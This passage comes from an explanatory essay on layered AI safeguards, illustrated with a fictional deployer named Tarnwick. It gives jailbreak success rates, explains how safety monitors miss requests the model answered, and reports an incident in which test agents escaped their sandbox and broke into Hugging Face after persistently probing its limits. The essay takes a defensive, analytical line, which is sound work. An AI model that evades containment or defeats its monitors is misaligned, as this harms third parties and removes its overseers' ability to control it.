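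Five of the seven layers also made no detectable difference to the main attack, which succeeded 74% of the time without safeguards. It succeeded 3% of the time against the guard model alone, and 65% of the time against a safeguard that compares answers to slightly altered copies of the prompt. A second kind of attack got past the guard model 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

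Combining the results of separate tests also made the whole system look better than it was. The combined estimate understated how often attacks succeeded wherever the data allowed a comparison, and it predicted that the system would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts when it actually refused 83%. A deployer that adds layers without testing them together could end up with a nearly unusable assistant.

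These results come from old, small models. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* notes that an earlier version of the experiment covered only single-message jailbreaks and included no hand-written rules. The experiment therefore can't show whether Tarnwick's repair account would fail along with the filter. It probably wouldn't, because the two work so differently, but Tarnwick has better evidence from its own tester, who got past the filter but not the account.

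*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) raises another problem in its title. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and a monitor flags 90 of the 100. If the model refused 88 of those 90, the monitor catches only two of the five requests the model answered. Its detection rate is 90% overall but 40% on the answered requests, where the monitor is needed. Tarnwick can check for this by scoring its filter only on harmful requests that the model has answered.

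*Safety Cases* (2024) suggests a way to argue that layers won't fail together. The developer first shows that unrelated failures are unlikely to coincide, then lists every cause that could defeat several layers at once and argues that each is improbable. Like Tarnwick's register, the list can contain only what somebody thought of. Tarnwick should therefore count two safeguards as separate barriers only if it has tested the second on attacks that got past the first.

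### What OpenAI changed about sandboxing

OpenAI had adopted defence in depth as a principle by April 2025, when it cited the principle while updating the policy that governs its riskiest models. In July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI concluded that "we should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models".

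The company ran these tests without its other safeguards. It left off the classifiers that block cyberattacks so that it could measure what the models could do, and its chain-of-thought monitors weren't running either. The sandbox was therefore close to being the only barrier, regardless of the policy. A deployer should rate a safeguard separately for each use, because the other safeguards may be switched off in some of them.

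OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company is changing the sandbox and what surrounds it:

- High-risk code has to run in virtual machines that separate it from the underlying computer.
- Two separate sets of controls restrict network access, one at the sandbox and one at the wider cluster of computers.
- High-risk work can't reach the internet directly or through another service.
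- OpenAI removed the shared software service that the agents had used to get out, and is isolating or replacing others.
- Staff are getting tools to stop a whole class of tests at once.

OpenAI has also changed what happens after a warning. In late June, an alert led staff to suspicious activity in a test of the same kind, and they decided they didn't need to stop the test. The company now sets a 30-minute limit for ruling out a serious alert, which makes it harder to leave such a test running.

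OpenAI now relies on different safeguards at different stages. During training, when it knows less about how a model will behave, it depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. Once more people can use the model, it depends more on the model's training and on controls in the surrounding system. Sandboxing used to be nearly the only barrier but is now one of several, and OpenAI relies on it even less as a model approaches release.

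There is some evidence that the missing layers would have helped. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in a later test, adding the instructions and software used with models in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. These are the company's own findings about an event it had already studied closely, and the next failure may look different, but they still support keeping imperfect safeguards switched on.

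### Whether sandboxing failed or one sandbox did

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, blames a poorly built sandbox. He thinks proper configuration would have changed the outcome, and recommends scoring the strength of each part of a sandbox on a scale from 0 to 4. A rule that a program can ignore gets 1, and a restriction that the program can't bypass but an operator could reconfigure gets 2. Tarnwick's limit on the repair account would probably get 2, because an engineer in a hurry could widen it.

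Olson concludes in *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face* that sandboxes become harder to rely on as the models inside them improve, even if engineers build the sandboxes as carefully as before. A sandbox is software, so it can contain bugs, and AI models are getting better at finding them.

Both accounts explain part of what happened. The flaws in the shared service were ordinary bugs that engineers could fix, and a better design would have given the agents fewer ways out. But the models had also changed. In a separate July account of a new model, OpenAI wrote that earlier models usually stopped when they reached a sandbox's limits, whereas the new one often kept trying. A flaw that no model would have tried to find a year earlier had become a serious risk. OpenAI was right to rely less on the technique as well as repair the sandbox.

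Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticised OpenAI for relying on a risk assessment made at the start of the test. He told Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, that a long task can create new risks as the AI gains new abilities, and he wants a fresh assessment after each such change. Tarnwick should likewise reconsider its levels of reliance whenever a new tool prompts a re-test.

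More layers of defense may also distract a company from the underlying fault. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi calls monitoring "a fine defense-in-depth strategy" but doesn't consider it a lasting answer to models that work around their restrictions. He compares repeatedly patching individual failures to "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI partly agrees, acknowledging in *Path to Astra* that monitoring can't replace training models to behave well. Tarnwick can't retrain its vendor's model, so it has to use other barriers.

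### Making attacks expensive

Many people defend imperfect safeguards by arguing that a safeguard only has to make an attack more trouble than it is worth. Clymer and colleagues' safety case works this way, since it measures safeguards by how much of a novice's time they use up.

This can work for a small web host. A shop owner who would gain €300 from knocking a rival offline for a day has no reason to spend €400 finding a jailbreak. FAR.AI's estimates for the two weaker models on its leaderboard are in this range, so even modest improvements could deter some attackers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who picked attempts from those tests at random would need about 12 tries on average to get one that Astra didn't refuse, and two or three with Sol.

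But attackers don't choose at random, and they can share what works. If 50 people use the jailbreak that cost €400 to find, the cost is €8 per person, and once somebody posts it online, others can use it for free. Repeated attempts can also be very cheap. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that prompt injection succeeds about half the time when the attacker gets ten attempts.

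The effort and expense of an attack are therefore a good reason to rely on a safeguard if each failed attempt has a consequence for the attacker, such as a suspended account, and the harm requires many successes. They are a poor reason if one success is enough and the method is easy to pass on.

### Attackers who use another model

One company's defence in depth also has limited effect because, as FAR.AI points out, attackers will choose the weakest capable model. Help Net Security reports that open-weight models, which people can modify to remove refusals, are less than a year behind the best proprietary ones. On that estimate, refusing to give a piece of advice may delay a determined attacker by less than a year.

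The delay can still be valuable if shops use it to patch their plug-ins. But the benefit shrinks as freely available models improve, so Tarnwick has a reason to set a date after which it will no longer rely on refusals.

The argument applies to advice but not to server access. If ten customers a year want advice on attacking a shop, and eight would get it from another model if Tarnwick's assistant refused, the refusals stop only two. But no other model can give them the assistant's access to Tarnwick's servers, so Tarnwick should spend money on limiting that access before trying to perfect the refusals.

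### Keeping a safeguard that works on some attacks

After an attack breaks a safeguard, somebody will suggest switching it off because it "doesn't work". Tarnwick can estimate what that would do. Suppose that of the roughly 104 customers a year who ask for help attacking a website, 80 ask in plain words, 20 copy the researcher's method and four use the tester's new wording. The model would answer 5% of the first group, 87% of the second and, say, 85% of the third, giving about 25 harmful answers a year.

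With the filter on, about three would get through, mostly to the four people with the new wording. Switching it off would raise the total to 25 and mostly help the least skilled attackers.

The filter also creates work for staff. If it still wrongly blocks 3% of the 1,500 repairs a week, staff will have to help about 2,340 honest customers a year. At five minutes each, that takes 195 hours, or nearly nine hours for every harmful answer the filter stops. Tarnwick would gladly accept this extra work if each answer could lead to a break-in. If the answers only repeat public tutorials, Tarnwick might loosen the filter's threshold or stop using it for some requests.

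Switching off a partly broken safeguard can leave users worse off, which is a reason to keep running it but not to rely on it. If a manager sees that the filter blocked 22 harmful answers in a year and decides that staff no longer need to approve edits, that decision is dangerous because the count doesn't measure how well the filter would withstand the next person who studies it.

### Choosing a level

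The table combines the tests above. If two rows apply to the same safeguard and attacker, Tarnwick should use the lower level. It should record the level for each kind of attacker in the register, with a date.

| What the evidence shows | Level of reliance | What the assistant may do | What would change the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit on access held when testers assumed the model had failed | Sole barrier, for that harm only | Act without approval inside the limit | A new tool, a wider permission or a bug in the limit |
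| It passed an adaptive test, and another barrier stops most of what it misses | One of several barriers | Take actions that staff can easily reverse | An attack that gets past both |
| It stops plain and copied attacks but fails against a skilled tester | One of several barriers for novices; warnings only for experts | Give advice, with a person approving edits | Publication of the tester's method |
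| It misses the same attacks as another safeguard | Count the two as one barrier | Whatever the better of the two would justify alone | A test in which one stops what the other misses |
| It has passed only a fixed test, or Tarnwick has only the vendor's word | Source of warnings only | Nothing that depends on it | A successful adaptive test |
| It gives alerts, but nobody reads them or has authority to act | None | Nothing that depends on it | A named person who can stop the activity |
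| It fails on plain requests, or costs more than the harm it prevents | None; begin a staged withdrawal | Nothing that depends on it | A redesigned version that passes new tests |

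## Withdrawing a technique from use

Deprecation is the announced, staged withdrawal of a technique from uses for which people should no longer trust it. When a company loses trust in a safeguard, switching it off overnight may break other systems or remove what protection remains. If the company leaves it running and tells nobody, people will go on relying on it. Cryptographers have deprecated techniques for decades, sometimes very slowly.

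### The retirement of SHA-1

SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of 160 bits. When someone signs a contract digitally, the software signs the fingerprint instead of the whole file. The signature is trustworthy only if nobody can find a collision, which is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint. A forger who had two contracts with the same fingerprint could get someone to sign the harmless one, then attach the signature to the other.

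Finding a collision in an *n*-bit hash function by trying files at random takes on average

√(π/2) × 2^(*n*/2)

calculations, or about 1.5 × 10²⁴ for SHA-1. In 2005 a team led by Xiaoyun Wang described an attack that needed about 2⁶⁹, roughly 2,600 times fewer. That was still too many for anyone to carry out in practice, according to Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017), in *The first collision for full SHA-1*.

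The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for US federal agencies, began withdrawing SHA-1 before there was a working attack. In 2006 it told agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical, and to use the newer SHA-2 family for them after 2010. In 2011 it formally deprecated SHA-1 for new signatures.

In February 2017, Stevens and colleagues announced a public collision, two PDF files that looked different but had the same fingerprint. The calculations, about 2⁶³ of them, took 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics-processor time, spread over many machines. CWI, the Dutch institute where Stevens worked, explained in *Industry deprecation proved to be too slow* (2017) that a forger could make two contracts with the same fingerprint but very different fees. The team offered a free tool for detecting such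 files and planned to wait 90 days before releasing software to create them.

In 2020 *SHA-1 is a Shambles* described a stronger attack, which let Leurent and Peyrin impersonate someone in a system for signing messages. Two years later NIST gave agencies until 31 December 2030, 25 years after the first attack, to stop using SHA-1 to protect anything. NIST will then move any certified product that still lists SHA-1 as approved to a historical list.

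### NIST's four categories

*Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2019) defines four statuses, and NIST assigns one separately to each use of an algorithm.

| Status | What it means | SHA-1 in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Safe to use, with no known security risk if users follow the guidance | Uses that don't depend on the absence of collisions |
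| Deprecated | Users may still protect information with it but must accept some risk | None |
| Legacy use | Users may only process information that it already protects | Checking old signatures |
| Disallowed | Users may no longer protect information with it | Creating signatures, with a few exceptions |

SHA-1 could be disallowed for one purpose and acceptable for another because the attacks had disproved only one assumption about it. This still confuses people. In *Openssl 3.5 FIPS and SHA-1*, posted to a software mailing list in January, Goldman (2026) asked whether SHA-1 was really approved. Another subscriber replied that it was, for uses that depend on a different assumption, that an attacker given one message can't easily find a second with the same fingerprint.

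NIST's draft revision of *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (2024) would deprecate the remaining protective uses through 2030 and disallow them afterwards. Under the draft, software should by default trust a document whose old signature is checked with a legacy algorithm no more than an unsigned one. It may trust the document more if other evidence, such as a local log, shows that nobody altered the signature before the algorithm lost its approval.

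An organisation that considers the risk of a deprecated algorithm too high should treat the algorithm as disallowed, even if NIST still allows it. NIST can also stop new uses of an algorithm before old ones. When it deprecated the encryption algorithm three-key TDEA, agencies could keep using it in existing applications until the end of 2023 but couldn't add it to new ones.

### Why systems kept using SHA-1

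Stevens and colleagues attribute much of the delay to the lack of an actual collision. For eleven years companies had heard that someone might find one, but the cost seemed too high for anyone to try.

Forecasts of the cost of attacking SHA-1 gave certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' identities, another reason to wait. A 2012 estimate put the cost at $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. *Why Google is Hurrying the Web to Kill SHA-1* (2014) describes how a group of these companies used the figures to argue that Google was moving too fast, and suggested that there would be no practical attack until 2018. But the estimate accounted only for cheaper computers, not for better methods of attack. In 2015, Stevens and two co-authors put the cost at only $75,000 to $120,000. Supporters of a proposal to keep issuing SHA-1 certificates for longer then withdrew it.

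Old equipment was harder to change. Certificate authorities sold SHA-1 certificates to customers whose devices couldn't use anything newer, and up to 10% of credit-card payment systems were outside the industry's restrictions. Software defaults also kept SHA-1 in use. After Leurent and Peyrin reported their attack, the modern version of GnuPG, a free program for signing and encrypting messages, began rejecting SHA-1 signatures, but the older version kept SHA-1 as its default for certifying identities.

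Companies moved faster on the web, where browser makers could make SHA-1 inconvenient to use. In *Intent to Deprecate*, Chrome's developers said they wanted a smoother transition than they had with MD5, an earlier hash function. Researchers had broken MD5 for most purposes in 2004, but Chrome couldn't drop it until December 2011. Corporate users were then surprised when some of their security products stopped working. For SHA-1, Chrome started with warnings. In September 2014, Chromium Blog's *Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1* announced that from November the browser would no longer show a site as fully trustworthy if its SHA-1 certificate was valid beyond 1 January 2017. By 2020 only about 1% of website certificates used SHA-1, down from 20% in 2017. Progress was slower outside website certificates. Leurent and Peyrin found that more than 3% of the million most popular servers still allowed SHA-1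 signatures within secure connections.

Stevens concluded that much of the industry had moved away from SHA-1 too slowly. Even the web had almost no time to spare, since Chrome and Firefox stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in early 2017, around the time his team published the collision. Waiting for a public attack is also dangerous because somebody may already have a secret one. Flame, espionage malware that researchers found in 2012, infected computers through a Windows update that its creators had forged using an unpublished attack on MD5.

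### How far the comparison holds

No standards body declares AI safety techniques unsound as NIST does for hash functions, and one that tried would have trouble defining what it was withdrawing. Every correct implementation of SHA-1 gives the same fingerprint for the same file, so a collision found in one affects them all. But two developers can use refusal training on different models with different examples, and an attack that defeats one model may fail against the other. A withdrawal notice would therefore have to name a particular safeguard on a particular model.

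Cryptographers also have an agreed measure of strength, in which each extra bit doubles the work an attacker has to do. In 2014, NIST raised its minimum for protecting federal data to 112 bits, up from 80. Having this measure lets NIST announce retirement dates many years ahead. The nearest equivalent for AI is FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to find a jailbreak, but they apply only to attackers who search the way its team did. Cryptographic strength is also an estimate, and SHA-1's resistance to collisions fell from about 80 bits to 63 as attack methods improved. Researchers can still compare attacks on SHA-1 by counting how many times each one performs the same calculation, but they have no comparable unit for persuasive prompts.

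Agencies that gave up SHA-1 could switch to SHA-2, which already existed, but deployers of AI safety techniques often have no replacement. Korbak, for example, said that monitoring a model's chain of thought had no good substitute. If so, a deployer that stops trusting this monitoring has to withdraw any permissions that relied on it, such as letting an assistant edit code without a person's approval.

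AI safeguards can fail partially, as SHA-1 did. Tarnwick's filter stops customers who copy the researcher's wording but misses about half of a skilled tester's attempts. SHA-1 remained useful for some purposes after it had failed at others, and NIST gave each use its own status. That practice suits AI safeguards well, though Tarnwick would need to assign statuses by type of attacker as well as by use.

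Developers already withdraw safeguards from particular roles. Anthropic replaced the classifiers that judged questions and answers separately, and OpenAI decided it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. Each company made its decision about its own systems, but other companies may have the same weakness. Tarnwick's filter reads only the assistant's answers, so Anthropic's decision was a good reason to check whether the filter also needed to read the questions.

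The rule for legacy signatures also applies here. Code that the assistant repaired before October may still be running on customers' sites, and staff may assume it is safe because it passed the filter. Tarnwick should treat that code as unscreened unless it has other evidence that the code is safe, such as a backup that shows exactly what changed.

### The steps of a withdrawal

A developer or deployer should decide what would make it withdraw a safeguard before anyone has broken it. For a probe, it might decide to begin withdrawal if a tester who knows the design succeeds in more than half of 50 attempts, and can still do so after one repair. It should also limit how long it can keep relying on the safeguard after that finding. Otherwise, it may end up arguing, as the certificate authorities did, about whether an attack is practical yet.

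The company should notify everyone who depends on the safeguard, including its own staff. The notice has to specify which assumption failed, for which uses and versions, and what recipients need to do by when.

On the day of the notice, the company should remove the safeguard from its safety arguments, even if the safeguard will keep running for months. Suppose the company relies on refusals, a probe and a classifier, which together miss 1 in 10,000 harmful requests if they fail independently. If the probe misses 10% on its own, the combined figure rises to 10 in 10,000 once the probe no longer counts. If the company had promised no more than 5 in 10,000, it must immediately add another barrier or restrict the product. It can't count the new barrier until that barrier has passed its own tests.

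The old and new safeguards should then run together for a while, so that engineers can see what the new one misses. To be 95% confident that a new probe misses no more than 1% of the harmful requests the old one catches, they need about 300 such requests with no misses. At two harmful requests a week, this would take Tarnwick almost three years. A developer with 500 customers like Tarnwick would need only a few days. Either company could use test requests instead. It would also need to test the probe against adaptive attacks, because real traffic may contain none.

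False alarms can add up during this period. If each probe wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, and these are mostly different requests, together they block nearly 2%. To avoid this, the developer might at first use the new probe only to raise alerts, then switch to blocking with it and keep the old one only for alerts.

A company can also move its customers straight to the long-term replacement so that they don't have to switch twice. NIST's 2024 draft proposes that agencies go directly to signature algorithms that resist quantum computers, instead of first moving to stronger versions of the existing ones. NIST could propose this because the existing algorithms didn't seem in imminent danger. But a developer whose probe is already failing should install a temporary replacement, even if a better design is a few months away.

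Finally, someone who didn't manage the withdrawal should look for anything that still depends on the old probe. An alert may use its score, or a second classifier may run only when the probe flags a request. The reviewer can switch the probe off in a test copy of the system and see what stops working. They should also check old defaults, since an engineer who restores a backup could bring the probe back without noticing.

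### A notice for the probe

Tarnwick can't withdraw the probe on its assistant, because the developer runs it. The developer might send customers this notice, in which all the details are invented:

> From today, 16 November 2026, we are withdrawing Cyber Probe 2 as a safety barrier. The probe looks for requests for help with cyberattacks in versions 6.1 and 6.2 of our model. We assumed that it would still recognise these requests when someone tried to hide them from it, but a tester who knew the design got past it in 41 of 50 attempts. It still flags 92 of 100 undisguised requests, and we will keep it running as a source of warnings. You can no longer count it as a barrier in your safety assessments or launch features that depend on it. On 1 December we will start running Cyber Probe 3 alongside it. Both will send suspicious requests to our safety classifier, so you may see more blocked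 replies. By 29 January we will tell you how Cyber Probe 3 performed against adaptive attacks. If it fails, we will send every request to the classifier. We will switch off Cyber Probe 2 on 1 March 2027, or sooner if its warnings stop being useful. If you keep old probe scores, a low score is not evidence that a conversation was harmless. Our security desk can tell you which of your services are affected. We are not publishing the attack.

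Under its assumption register, Tarnwick already has to plan as if the probe were absent, so the 41 successful attacks don't change the company's safety argument. The sentence about the classifier might change that argument, because it suggests that the classifier now reads only what a probe has flagged. Tarnwick should ask the developer whether this is true. If it is, Tarnwick should that day stop counting the developer's classifier as a separate barrier.

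### Retiring an evaluation

A company may also need to withdraw a test. Tarnwick's June test of plainly worded requests can no longer support any claim about customers who reword theirs, so Tarnwick should stop using it for that purpose. It should keep the test to check whether a new model has become worse at refusing plainly worded requests.

Other tests lose their value because the answers leak. This would happen to the researcher's 30 requests if the developer trained its classifier on them. A test may also become too easy, or staff may find that it scores correct refusals as failures. Tarnwick should write down which of these problems it found and how many questions they affect, so that a supplier can't accuse it of dropping a test because it disliked the result.

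When Tarnwick introduces a new test, it should run the old and new tests once on the same model. Suppose the model answers 5% of the old requests and 12% of the new ones. Without that comparison, someone might later see the figure rise from 5% to 12% and conclude that a model update had weakened the refusals. Tarnwick should keep the old results in the register, marked with the date it stopped relying on them.

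### Open-weight models after a break

The developer of an open-weight model can announce that a safeguard has failed, but it can't update the copies people have already downloaded, which run without anyone else's approval. Browser makers had more control over SHA-1 certificates, because a website's certificate is useful only if visitors' browsers accept it. Google could make SHA-1 certificates useless by having Chrome reject them, even on servers whose owners ignored every warning.

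The developer can still put a notice on the download page, list the affected versions, release a repaired model and stop distributing the old one. Companies that host models for others can refuse to run the old model. These measures help honest deployers, who have a reason to replace a faulty model, but an attacker will keep the old copy.

Some honest deployers will miss the notice because they use a modified copy published under another name. A deployer should therefore record its copy's original model, the version, and a hash of the exact file, made with a current function such as SHA-256. If it replaces the model, it will also have to retrain and test any probe it built. Until then, it can limit the model's tools and access, as Tarnwick did with the repair account.

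Encryption presents a similar problem, because an eavesdropper can copy an encrypted message today and read it years later, once the algorithm has been broken. Withdrawing the algorithm doesn't protect messages that have already been copied. Barker and Roginsky therefore repeat NIST's advice to choose protection that will last as long as the information needs it. In 2019, for example, they considered 112 bits of security insufficient for data that had to stay secret for 15 years, because NIST planned to require stronger protection from 2030.

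Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can ask how long the model's abilities will remain dangerous. If the model can give advice on attacking websites, and other free models will soon give equally good advice, its refusals may matter for only a year. If it can help someone make a biological weapon, the danger could last for decades. Nobody has shown that refusal training can withstand attack for that long, so the developer should assume the refusals are already gone when deciding whether to release such a model.
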